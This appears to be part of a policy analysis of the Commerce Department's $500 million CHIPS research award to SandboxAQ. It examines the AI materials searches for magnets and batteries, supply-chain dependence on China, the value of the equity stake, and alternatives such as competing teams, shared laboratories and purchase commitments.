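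Atomic-scale screening does not capture this. A grain five micrometres across contains roughly nine trillion atoms, while DFT usually handles a few hundred. Machine-learned potentials can handle far more, but still far fewer than a whole grain contains, and they do not normally predict magnetic behaviour. Researchers can simulate grains with separate software, but they must specify what the grains and boundaries look like.

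Even anisotropy is hard to calculate, because the energies involved are so small. A K of 1 MJ/m³ in iron-nickel is about 0.00007 eV per atom, less than a thousandth of the 0.1 eV margin that Microsoft's researchers used to judge whether a crystal was stable. DFT can estimate anisotropy with a special calculation for each candidate, but SandboxAQ's catalyst model can't because it has only a single label for spin.

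The company can still use software to reject the many compounds with too little magnetisation or anisotropy. After that, researchers have to melt, mill, align and heat each remaining compound, usually many times. SandboxAQ does not appear to have published any work on permanent magnets, so this programme starts with less public evidence than those on catalysts or batteries.

### Making neodymium magnets in the United States

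The government could also reduce dependence on China by funding American factories to make the magnets that toolmakers already use. The recipe is known, and toolmakers would only need to check the new supplier's quality, not redesign their motors.

MP Materials already mines rare earths in California and makes magnets in Texas, and in 2025 the Defense Department became a large shareholder in the company. The Commerce Department has also put CHIPS Act money into Vulcan Elements, which plans to make 10,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets a year. If toolmakers shipped 10,000 machines a year with 50 kilograms of magnets in each (both figures are illustrative), they would need 500 tonnes, a twentieth of Vulcan's planned output.

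A domestic magnet plant would still need refined neodymium, and China dominates refining as well as magnet-making. Chinese producers could also cut their prices until an American plant lost money. Magnets for motors that run hot would need dysprosium or terbium as well, although manufacturers have learned to use less of these elements by concentrating them at the edges of the magnet's grains. Chip factories are kept at a steady, mild temperature, so many of their motors may need little or none of either.

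For a fab that needs magnets by 2030, domestic neodymium looks like the better choice. A rare-earth-free magnet would bring a more lasting gain because it would also remove the need for the mine and the refinery, but it has to be invented first. Once it exists, Niron would be one of its competitors, an example of the Cato Institute's worry about "a government-sponsored rival". Niron has also received public research money, so the government may end up funding both competitors.

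### What backup power a fab needs

The battery programme addresses power interruptions of very different lengths. The most common is a voltage sag, a dip that lasts a fraction of a second. The industry standard SEMI F47 requires tools to keep running when the voltage falls to half its normal level for a fifth of a second, or to 80 per cent for a full second. Capacitors and flywheels can carry tools through these sags without a battery.

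In a real outage, a fab needs an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries carry the load until diesel generators start. The generators usually start in less than a minute, but engineers allow several. Running 10 megawatts of critical equipment for five minutes takes about 830 kilowatt-hours. A large fab can draw 100 megawatts or more in total, so running the whole site for three days without grid power would take at least 7,200 megawatt-hours. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, lost power for days during the winter storm of February 2021, and a battery large enough to cover that outage would have been unaffordable with any chemistry.

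NIST says most backup systems rely on critical minerals such as lithium and cobalt, but gives no data. Lead-acid batteries, which contain neither, have long been the usual choice for backup power, and American companies make them largely from recycled American lead. Lithium-ion batteries have been replacing them in new installations because they take up less room and last roughly twice as long.

Weight matters little for batteries in a building. *AQVolt26* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists lead-acid batteries at 30 to 50 watt-hours per kilogram and lithium-ion at 265, so storing 830 kilowatt-hours would take 17 to 28 tonnes of lead-acid batteries or about three tonnes of lithium-ion. A real system would need more of either, since batteries deliver less when they discharge quickly, but a fab has room for either. A lithium-free backup made in America therefore already exists, and the research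 has to produce one that lasts longer and takes up less space.

### Whether lithium and cobalt come "primarily from China"

NIST's notice says that lithium and cobalt are "sourced primarily from China". That is wrong for mining and broadly right for the later stages.

| Stage | Lithium | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Australia over a third, Chile about a fifth, China about a sixth | Democratic Republic of the Congo about three quarters, China about 1 per cent |
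| Refining | China about 70 per cent | China nearly 80 per cent |
| Lithium-ion cells | China about 80 per cent | China about 80 per cent |

These approximate 2024 figures understate China's influence over cobalt, because Chinese companies own several of the largest Congolese mines. Congolese export policy is also a risk. The government suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas.

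Many backup systems use lithium iron phosphate cells, which contain no cobalt. These systems depend mainly on Chinese cathode material and finished cells, and an American lithium mine would do little to reduce that dependence.

The rare earths are 17 elements: scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides. Lithium and cobalt are not among them. Nellis wrote that the goal of the award is to make magnets and batteries without "rare earth elements from China". That description fits the magnets, but ordinary lithium-ion batteries contain hardly any rare earths.

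The October 2025 controls that China has paused until 10 January also cover some lithium-battery technology. Graphite forms the negative electrode in most lithium-ion cells. China has separately suspended stricter reviews of graphite exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

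### SandboxAQ's battery data and models

SandboxAQ plans to build the battery programme on AQVolt. SandboxAQ's undated *AQVolt brochure* shows an earlier version narrowing 154,859 materials to three candidates. The filters included stability, voltage, and an energy barrier of less than 1 eV for an ion to move through the material. The barrier limit is loose, because an ion making 10 trillion attempts a second at room temperature would cross a 1 eV barrier only about once every hour and a half, but a 0.3 eV barrier tens of millions of times a second. The three candidates may have barriers much lower than the filter required.

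The April 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues is more informative. Seven of its nine authors work at SandboxAQ and the other two at Nvidia. They studied halides (compounds of fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) as solid electrolytes that could replace the flammable liquid in ordinary lithium batteries.

Ions move through these soft crystals by pushing other atoms aside, so a model has to handle badly distorted arrangements of atoms. The researchers started with 4,911 lithium halides, including some they created by inserting lithium into known compounds or swapping one halogen for another. They used an existing machine-learned potential to simulate these at up to 1,500 kelvin, which produced more than 200 million arrangements. They then ran DFT on a varied sample and added results from short DFT-based simulations, for a total of 322,656 calculations. The work took about five million processor-hours.

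The researchers then trained models on this dataset together with two general ones. The energy error on strained lithium halides fell from 52–85 meV per atom to 15–24 meV, but the model became somewhat less accurate on the formation energies of stable halides. Adding a fourth dataset of nearly relaxed crystals reduced that loss of accuracy, but it raised the failure rate from 0.2 per cent to 12.9 per cent in a test that stretched and squeezed 1,000 structures. A company would therefore need one model to judge stability and another to simulate moving ions.

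#### Predicting conductivity

Kim and colleagues also compared the model with laboratory measurements, which SandboxAQ's catalyst study did not do. They simulated how far the lithium ions wandered, calculated the diffusion coefficient D, and converted it into conductivity:

σ = nq²D/(k_BT)

Here n is the number of mobile ions per unit volume and q is the charge on each. For nine lithium halides, the new model's average error in conductivity was 0.6 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm), compared with 4.2 for an existing model. The existing model overestimated conductivity nearly twice as often, so laboratories using the new one should test fewer poor candidates.

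Nine materials is a small test. The researchers acknowledge that the two models also had different designs, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. On 63 lithium electrolytes that were not halides, the new model's average error was 149 mS/cm, far larger than the conductivity of any good solid electrolyte. The older model's average error was 2,081 mS/cm, but it was more accurate than the new model on slightly more than half of these electrolytes.

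An error of 0.6 mS/cm in conductivity matters for backup power because the battery must discharge quickly. A cell that stores 2 milliamp-hours per square centimetre and empties in five minutes loses 0.12 volts across a 50-micrometre electrolyte with a conductivity of 1 mS/cm. If the real conductivity is 0.4 mS/cm, the loss rises to 0.3 volts, about a tenth of a typical cell's voltage.

The larger problem is that SandboxAQ has promised batteries that do not depend on lithium, but every material in AQVolt26 contains it. Kim and colleagues expect their sampling method to work for other solid electrolytes, such as sulphides and complex hydrides, which seems reasonable, but they did not test a sodium or zinc electrolyte. Sodium ions are about a third larger than lithium ions and often prefer different crystal structures, so the company would need new data.

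It would also need to check the other elements in each formula. One of the best known halide electrolytes, Li₃YCl₆, contains yttrium, as do the chlorides that Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory made. Yttrium is one of seven rare earths for which China has required export licenses since April 2025. Replacing the lithium with sodium would not remove the need for yttrium.

### Lithium-free batteries and who makes them

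Sodium-ion batteries work like lithium-ion ones but use sodium instead of lithium. They store less energy per kilogram, which matters little for batteries installed in buildings, and some versions charge and discharge very quickly. The United States also has enormous deposits of trona, a mineral that supplies sodium.

Zinc batteries use water-based electrolytes that do not burn. The American company ZincFive already sells nickel-zinc batteries for backup power in data centres, and fabs need similar backup. Nickel-zinc batteries can release their energy within minutes, but the United States imports most of its nickel. Zinc-bromine batteries are better suited to discharging over several hours, so they would be a poor match for the short gap before generators start.

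A solid-state battery has a solid electrolyte but can still contain lithium. SandboxAQ could meet both NIST's request and its own promise by developing a solid-state sodium battery. One type, sodium-sulphur with a ceramic electrolyte, has been used for decades but runs at about 300°C. Room-temperature versions are still mostly in laboratories. Solid electrolytes generally conduct less well than liquids and can react with the electrodes, as Kim and colleagues note. Both problems are worse in a battery that has to deliver high power after sitting idle for months. NIST's alternative, a "hybrid" system, could be a battery containing some liquid or one paired with capacitors, but the notice does not define the term.

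American fabs that switched to lithium-free batteries could easily remain dependent on China. Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, lead in making sodium-ion cells, and much of the machinery and know-how carries over from their lithium-ion factories. If the fabs bought Chinese sodium-ion cells, an export ban could still stop deliveries. The switch would give them some protection, because another country could start making the cells without first securing lithium.

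Natron Energy developed a fast-discharging sodium-ion battery without lithium, cobalt or nickel for backup power in data centres, and opened a factory in Michigan in 2024. The battery worked, but the company could not raise enough money to turn its orders into steady production, and it closed in September 2025. SandboxAQ's manufacturing partners would also have to compete with Chinese producers, and backup systems for chip fabs are a small market for a battery factory.

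## What taxpayers may gain and what else the money could have paid for

The department could make money on SandboxAQ even if all four searches fail, because it holds shares in the whole company, including the drug-discovery and cybersecurity businesses. It could also lose money even if a search succeeds, for example if a new coolant keeps American fabs running but earns SandboxAQ very little. The financial return and the public benefit therefore need to be estimated separately.

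### What the shares might be worth

The size of the stake is unpublished, so the figures here are illustrations. When a company issues new shares, the buyer's stake is the money invested, I, divided by the company's value once that money has arrived, which is the earlier value V plus I:

stake = I/(V + I)

If the whole $500 million bought new shares at SandboxAQ's April 2025 valuation of $5.75 billion, the department would own 500 ÷ (5,750 + 500), or 8 per cent, of the company. If half the money bought shares and the rest was a grant, it would own about 4 per cent. domain-b's *US awards $500 million to SandboxAQ for chipmaking materials research* (2026) still used the $5.75 billion valuation on the day of the announcement.

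A higher valuation also shrinks the stake. The second and third rows below use the valuations from DefiLlama and Forge, minus the $500 million of new money they appear to include.

| Company's value before the award | Stake if $500 million buys shares | Stake if $250 million buys shares |
|---|---|---|
| $5.75 billion | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| $9.34 billion | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| $13.39 billion | 3.6% | 1.8% |

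The price of the shares matters more than the percentage of the company they represent, since 3.6 per cent of a company worth $13.89 billion and 8 per cent of one worth $6.25 billion are both worth $500 million. If the department paid a fair price, it swapped cash for an asset of equal value, and on paper the award contains no subsidy. If the shares were worth only $250 million at signing, the other $250 million is a subsidy that only royalties or public benefits can offset.

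Even if the price looks fair on paper, the deal may be worse for taxpayers than it seems. Private investors would normally let the company spend their money wherever it expected the most profit, but the department wants much of this money spent on four difficult searches. The $500 million therefore probably adds less to SandboxAQ's value than the same amount from private investors would.

The department would get its $500 million back by selling its 8 per cent stake when SandboxAQ is worth $6.25 billion. But the government borrows at interest, and at an illustrative 4.5 per cent a year, $500 million grows to about $776 million over ten years. The company would have to be worth $9.7 billion for the stake to cover that. If SandboxAQ issued more shares to later investors and the department's stake fell to 6.4 per cent, the company would have to be worth $12.1 billion, nearly twice its value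 just after the deal.

The department has already seen a gain of that size on its Intel shares, which rose fivefold in 11 months. But Intel's shares trade every day, while SandboxAQ is private, and the department may struggle to sell its non-voting shares before the company goes public or another company buys it.

How much the Commerce Department would recover if SandboxAQ were sold at a low price depends on its class of shares, which neither NIST nor SandboxAQ has disclosed. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them take back their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything. SandboxAQ had raised about $1 billion before the award. If the company later sold for $1 billion, the earlier investors could take all of it, and the department would get nothing if it held ordinary shares. If it held preferred shares of the same rank as theirs, it would get about $333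 million, because it would have supplied a third of the $1.5 billion invested.

### What a royalty might bring in

A hypothetical magnet shows the likely scale of the royalties. If toolmakers bought 500 tonnes of it each year at $100 a kilogram, sales would be $50 million. If SandboxAQ charged the manufacturer 5 per cent of sales, it would receive $2.5 million a year, and the department's tenth of that fee would be $250,000.

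The department would then receive $250,000 a year. Over 20 years, roughly the life of a patent, that adds up to $5 million, or 1 per cent of the award. To recover $500 million in that time at the same rates, it would need magnet sales of $5 billion a year. Even a royalty of 5 per cent on the sales themselves would bring in only $2.5 million a year from toolmakers.

These rates are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Chip factories and their toolmakers are a small market for magnets and batteries, so a new magnet or battery material would have to succeed in cars, wind turbines or the power grid to earn a large royalty. A coolant for plasma etching has fewer customers outside chipmaking. The department's royalty income could therefore depend mostly on uses unrelated to the award's purpose.

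### Why secure supply appears in neither sum

Suppose that losing a foreign material would cost American companies and their customers $10 billion, that the chance of this is 2 per cent a year, and that a domestic substitute would halve the damage. The expected benefit of the substitute is:

0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

On these made-up figures, the public benefit from a successful material would equal the award in five years, even if the department earned nothing. SandboxAQ would capture little of that $100 million, because the carmakers and hospitals that avoid a chip shortage pay it nothing. Avoided shortages and cleaner water near a fab therefore hardly affect the share price or the royalty.

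Conversely, SandboxAQ's shares might triple because a drug company bought its software, which would not make any fab safer. A rising share price would therefore be weak evidence that the award had done what the department wanted.

Only benefits that the award causes count as gains for taxpayers. When the department judges subsidies for factories that make chip materials or equipment, it considers how much a project needs the money to be viable in the United States, according to GAO. The five criteria in the research funding notice don't include this. If SandboxAQ's investors would have paid for some of the four searches anyway, the public gets less additional research from the award than its size suggests.

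### Comparison with the office's other deals

GAO counted three final research awards between September 2025 and July 2026, worth $900 million in all, and each gives the department shares. SandboxAQ received more than half the money. I-Pulse received $250 million to develop silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments, and xLight received $150 million to develop a new light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns.

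The xLight award came from a separate request for applications, limited to facilities that use particle accelerators as light sources. That gives the office one testable goal for xLight, compared with four goals for SandboxAQ. DeHaven reports that under the December 2025 letter of intent, xLight would receive up to $150 million in exchange for $150 million of equity.

The quantum programme spreads its money more widely. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* lists $1 billion for IBM and $375 million for GlobalFoundries to manufacture quantum chips, and $638 million for seven companies that build quantum computers. Those seven use five types of hardware, which the office calls a "portfolio approach". SandboxAQ's $500 million is nearly four fifths of the total for those seven companies.

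| Recipient | Award | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Non-voting stake of undisclosed size; no milestones |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Stake of undisclosed size |
| xLight | $150 million | $150 million of equity, under the letter of intent |
| GlobalFoundries | Up to $375 million | Payments depend on milestones over five years |
| D-Wave, Rigetti, Quantinuum | Up to $100 million each | Shares worth $100 million each; about half the cash depends on milestones |
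| PsiQuantum, Atom Computing | Up to $100 million each | Minority stakes |
| Diraq | Up to $38 million | Minority stake |

The department signed five of the quantum awards on 8 September. It announced Atom Computing's final award on 13 November (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026) and Diraq's the same month. The final quantum awards now total up to $913 million. IBM and Infleqtion, which account for the other $1.1 billion, do not appear to have signed final agreements by early December.

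Several recipients agreed to give the department a dollar of equity for each dollar of funding. The Quantum Insider (2026) reported that D-Wave's letter of intent proposed $100 million in shares for $100 million in funding, and GAO found the same one-to-one exchange in a $277 million manufacturing award to USA Rare Earth. Rigetti, Quantinuum and xLight also fit this pattern. SandboxAQ may well have done the same. That would make it more likely that the department was the undisclosed buyer of $500 million of SandboxAQ shares in May, though the evidence is still circumstantial.

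The milestones give taxpayers some protection even if share prices fall. Ivezic found that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum have already given the department all the shares they owed it. If one of them missed every milestone, the department would have paid about $50 million for shares worth $100 million when it received them, unless the contract makes it return some. The shares would probably have fallen by then, but taxpayers would at least have kept the unpaid cash. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award* (2026) reports that GlobalFoundries' payments also depend on milestones, over five years.

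Outsiders can also check some of the technical aims. D-Wave plans one system with 100,000 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and a different type of system with 10,000, according to The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Finalizes $100M U.S. Government Agreement for Quantum Computing R&D*. Quantum Computing Report adds that the 10,000-qubit machine should support 100 error-corrected qubits and run more than a million operations. The payment milestones may differ from these targets. For SandboxAQ, an equivalent target would be a boiling point and a pour point for the coolant, or an energy product for the magnet, but neither the company nor the department has published one.

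### What the research money was first meant for

The original plan gave most of the $11 billion to shared research. Between November 2023 and January 2025, the department signed agreements worth $7.4 billion with Natcast to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members and began work on three shared facilities:

- **Lithography, in Albany, New York.** Natcast committed $825 million to give members access to extreme ultraviolet machines.
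- **Prototyping, in Arizona.** Members would have developed and tested new materials and devices there, at a scale between a university laboratory and a factory.
- **Design and collaboration, in California.** The plan included training and secure cloud services for chip designers.

The Arizona facility would have been the most useful for the kind of work SandboxAQ is now doing. SandboxAQ's software can propose a catalyst, but a small company with a promising sample still needs somewhere to test it under factory conditions.

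Officials took some of their inspiration from imec, a non-profit chip research centre in Belgium, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). Imec began in 1984 with only government money, but by 2024 industry provided 75 per cent of its budget. The planners of Natcast hoped it would eventually support itself too.

When Lutnick cancelled the agreement in August 2025, he challenged its legality and called Natcast a "slush fund" for allies of the previous administration. He also complained that the agreement committed future administrations to annual payments and limited their right to end it. His deputy, Paul Dabbar, said the new funding notice would let the department move "on a business-like timeline".

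Former officials who spoke to Zhang anonymously expected the new approach to favour product development at private companies over riskier exploratory research. One thought neither approach was simply right or wrong, and described the choice as between spending the money quickly and building an institution to last for decades. Another warned that companies that had given Natcast years of their time might not join a replacement.

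#### GAO's findings and the department's response

GAO reported in August 2026 that the department, in changing course, had cancelled research awards worth about $7.8 billion, including a $285 million institute for computer models of factories, which had already registered more than 100 members. GAO also found that closing Natcast cost $64.1 million in payments to third parties, including for leases, and that the department lost at least two years of planning.

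Four years after Congress provided the $11 billion, the department had spent only $506.8 million of it. It spent $347.3 million on NIST's own research projects and $79.2 million on administration. Outside recipients whose awards were still in place had received just $16.1 million. This slow spending supports Lutnick's wish to move faster, though his cancellations caused part of the delay.

GAO asked the department for three things within a year: a detailed plan and timeline for the technology centre, a decision on two stalled $100 million packaging awards or another way to meet that part of the law, and a plan to bring back the industry advisory committee. The department agreed to all three. It said it was in talks with the existing recipients of packaging awards and would set up a new committee that would follow the law's directions better. GAO lists all three as open, and none would require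 the department to revisit the SandboxAQ award.

#### The earlier competition for AI materials research

The Biden administration planned a smaller program for the same kind of work. In October 2024, the department announced a competition worth up to $100 million for university-led teams to combine AI with automated experiments. The goal was to find more sustainable chipmaking materials that industry could adopt within five years.

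GAO's account of the research programmes mentions no award from this competition, and the department does not appear to have announced one. The competition probably lapsed when the department moved to a single funding notice in September 2025, but no public statement appears to confirm that.

Universities can still apply under the new notice, but according to Zhang, NIST staff "strongly recommended" that every applicant propose a financial return for taxpayers. Universities have no shares to offer, though they could offer royalties or a patent licence. The advice still favours applicants that look like an investment over university laboratories that publish their data for everyone.

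### The risk of backing one company

All four searches now depend on one company's software, management and finances. A weakness in the software could affect several of them at once, and if SandboxAQ ran out of money, all four could stop.

Outsiders know little about SandboxAQ's finances. As of July 2025, the company had not disclosed which of its products were earning revenue, according to The Quantum Insider's *SandboxAQ Raises $95 Million to Advance AI Models That Solve Real-World Problems* (2025). The Information reports that Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPrize Foundation, told Hidary at an investor conference in Riyadh that he had never seen a company "scale revenues as quickly", but the outlet later reported revenue of only $10 million for the first quarter of 2025.

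In a December 2025 lawsuit, a former SandboxAQ executive alleges that investors saw inflated revenue figures. The company denies this and calls the case a fabrication. No court appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December 2026.

The department signed the award about six months after the suit began, so officials had time to examine the company's accounts. NIST has not described what checks it made. Those checks matter because the department would have overpaid if it relied on a valuation that was too high. If it paid $500 million for 8 per cent of a company that was worth only half of $5.75 billion before the deal, the department's stake would be worth about $270 million.

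Funding a single company has advantages. SandboxAQ can reuse its software and experience in all four areas, while four separate teams might each have spent months building similar tools. The department also has only one contract to supervise. The risk would be smaller if the department could move money from a failing search to a better one, but neither side has published the terms that would determine this.

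### Other ways to spend $500 million

#### Several competing teams

Suppose that one well-funded team has a 20 per cent chance of finding a usable magnet. If five teams shared the same budget and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

Here p is each small team's chance of success with a fifth of the money. The five teams together match the single team if p is about 4.4 per cent, slightly more than a fifth of the single team's chance, and do better if p is higher. A higher p seems likely for the computer search, which is fairly cheap. SandboxAQ's first catalyst dataset took 400,000 hours of processor time, or about $1.2 million at an illustrative $3 an hour, before salaries. A higher p seems unlikely for scale-up, because a fifth of the money would build only part of a pilot plant, which would be useless.

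The five teams' chances of success are not fully independent either. Teams that train their models on the same kind of quantum calculation will share its errors, and all five will fail if no suitable magnet exists. The department would get more from five teams if they used different methods. For example, one could work on iron nitride and another on ways to make iron-nickel.

A staged competition could match funding to the cost of each stage. The department could give ten teams $15 million each for the search and first laboratory tests, then give the best three $50 million each and keep the remaining $200 million for pilot plants. It would then award most of the money after seeing laboratory results. The competition would need more officials and independent testers than a single award, and companies might hesitate to start work that could lose its funding after two years.

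#### Shared laboratories

A shared laboratory could help with the stages of materials development that AI shortens least, and companies that found their candidate materials without AI could use it too. Common equipment and procedures would make the results easier to compare, and the laboratory would remain useful if SandboxAQ's candidates failed.

The drawbacks of a shared laboratory are cost and time. The SandboxAQ award would have covered about 60 per cent of Natcast's $825 million commitment in Albany, at a site that has existed since 1997. Arizona State University compared its planned facility to a new national laboratory. With $500 million, the department would more realistically have bought testing equipment for existing laboratories. Companies may also refuse to bring their best formulas to a building they share with rivals, so a shared laboratory is better suited to tests and measurements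 than to work on secret formulas.

#### Purchase commitments

The department could instead promise to pay for a material once someone had made it. For example, it might subsidize fabs by $100 a litre on the first million litres of a PFAS-free coolant that met a published specification. The promise would cost $100 million if a coolant succeeded and almost nothing if none did. Companies would also choose their own methods, so a chemist with a good idea could compete with SandboxAQ's software on equal terms.

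The federal government has already done something similar for magnets. In its 2025 deal with MP Materials, the Defense Department guaranteed a minimum price for the company's neodymium-praseodymium products and agreed to ensure buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years. Unlike a research award, these guarantees address the risk that cheap Chinese magnets will drive an American producer out of business.

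But MP Materials already had a mine and a known recipe. A promise of future sales helps a company less when it must first find the material, because it has to pay its chemists for years before it sells anything. Investors might lend against the promise, but only if they believed a later administration would keep it, and Natcast's members have recent reason to doubt that. A purchase commitment could work now for magnets and batteries, where alternatives are on sale or close to it, but the department would still have to pay for some research before anyone could sell it an etching coolant that hasn't been invented.
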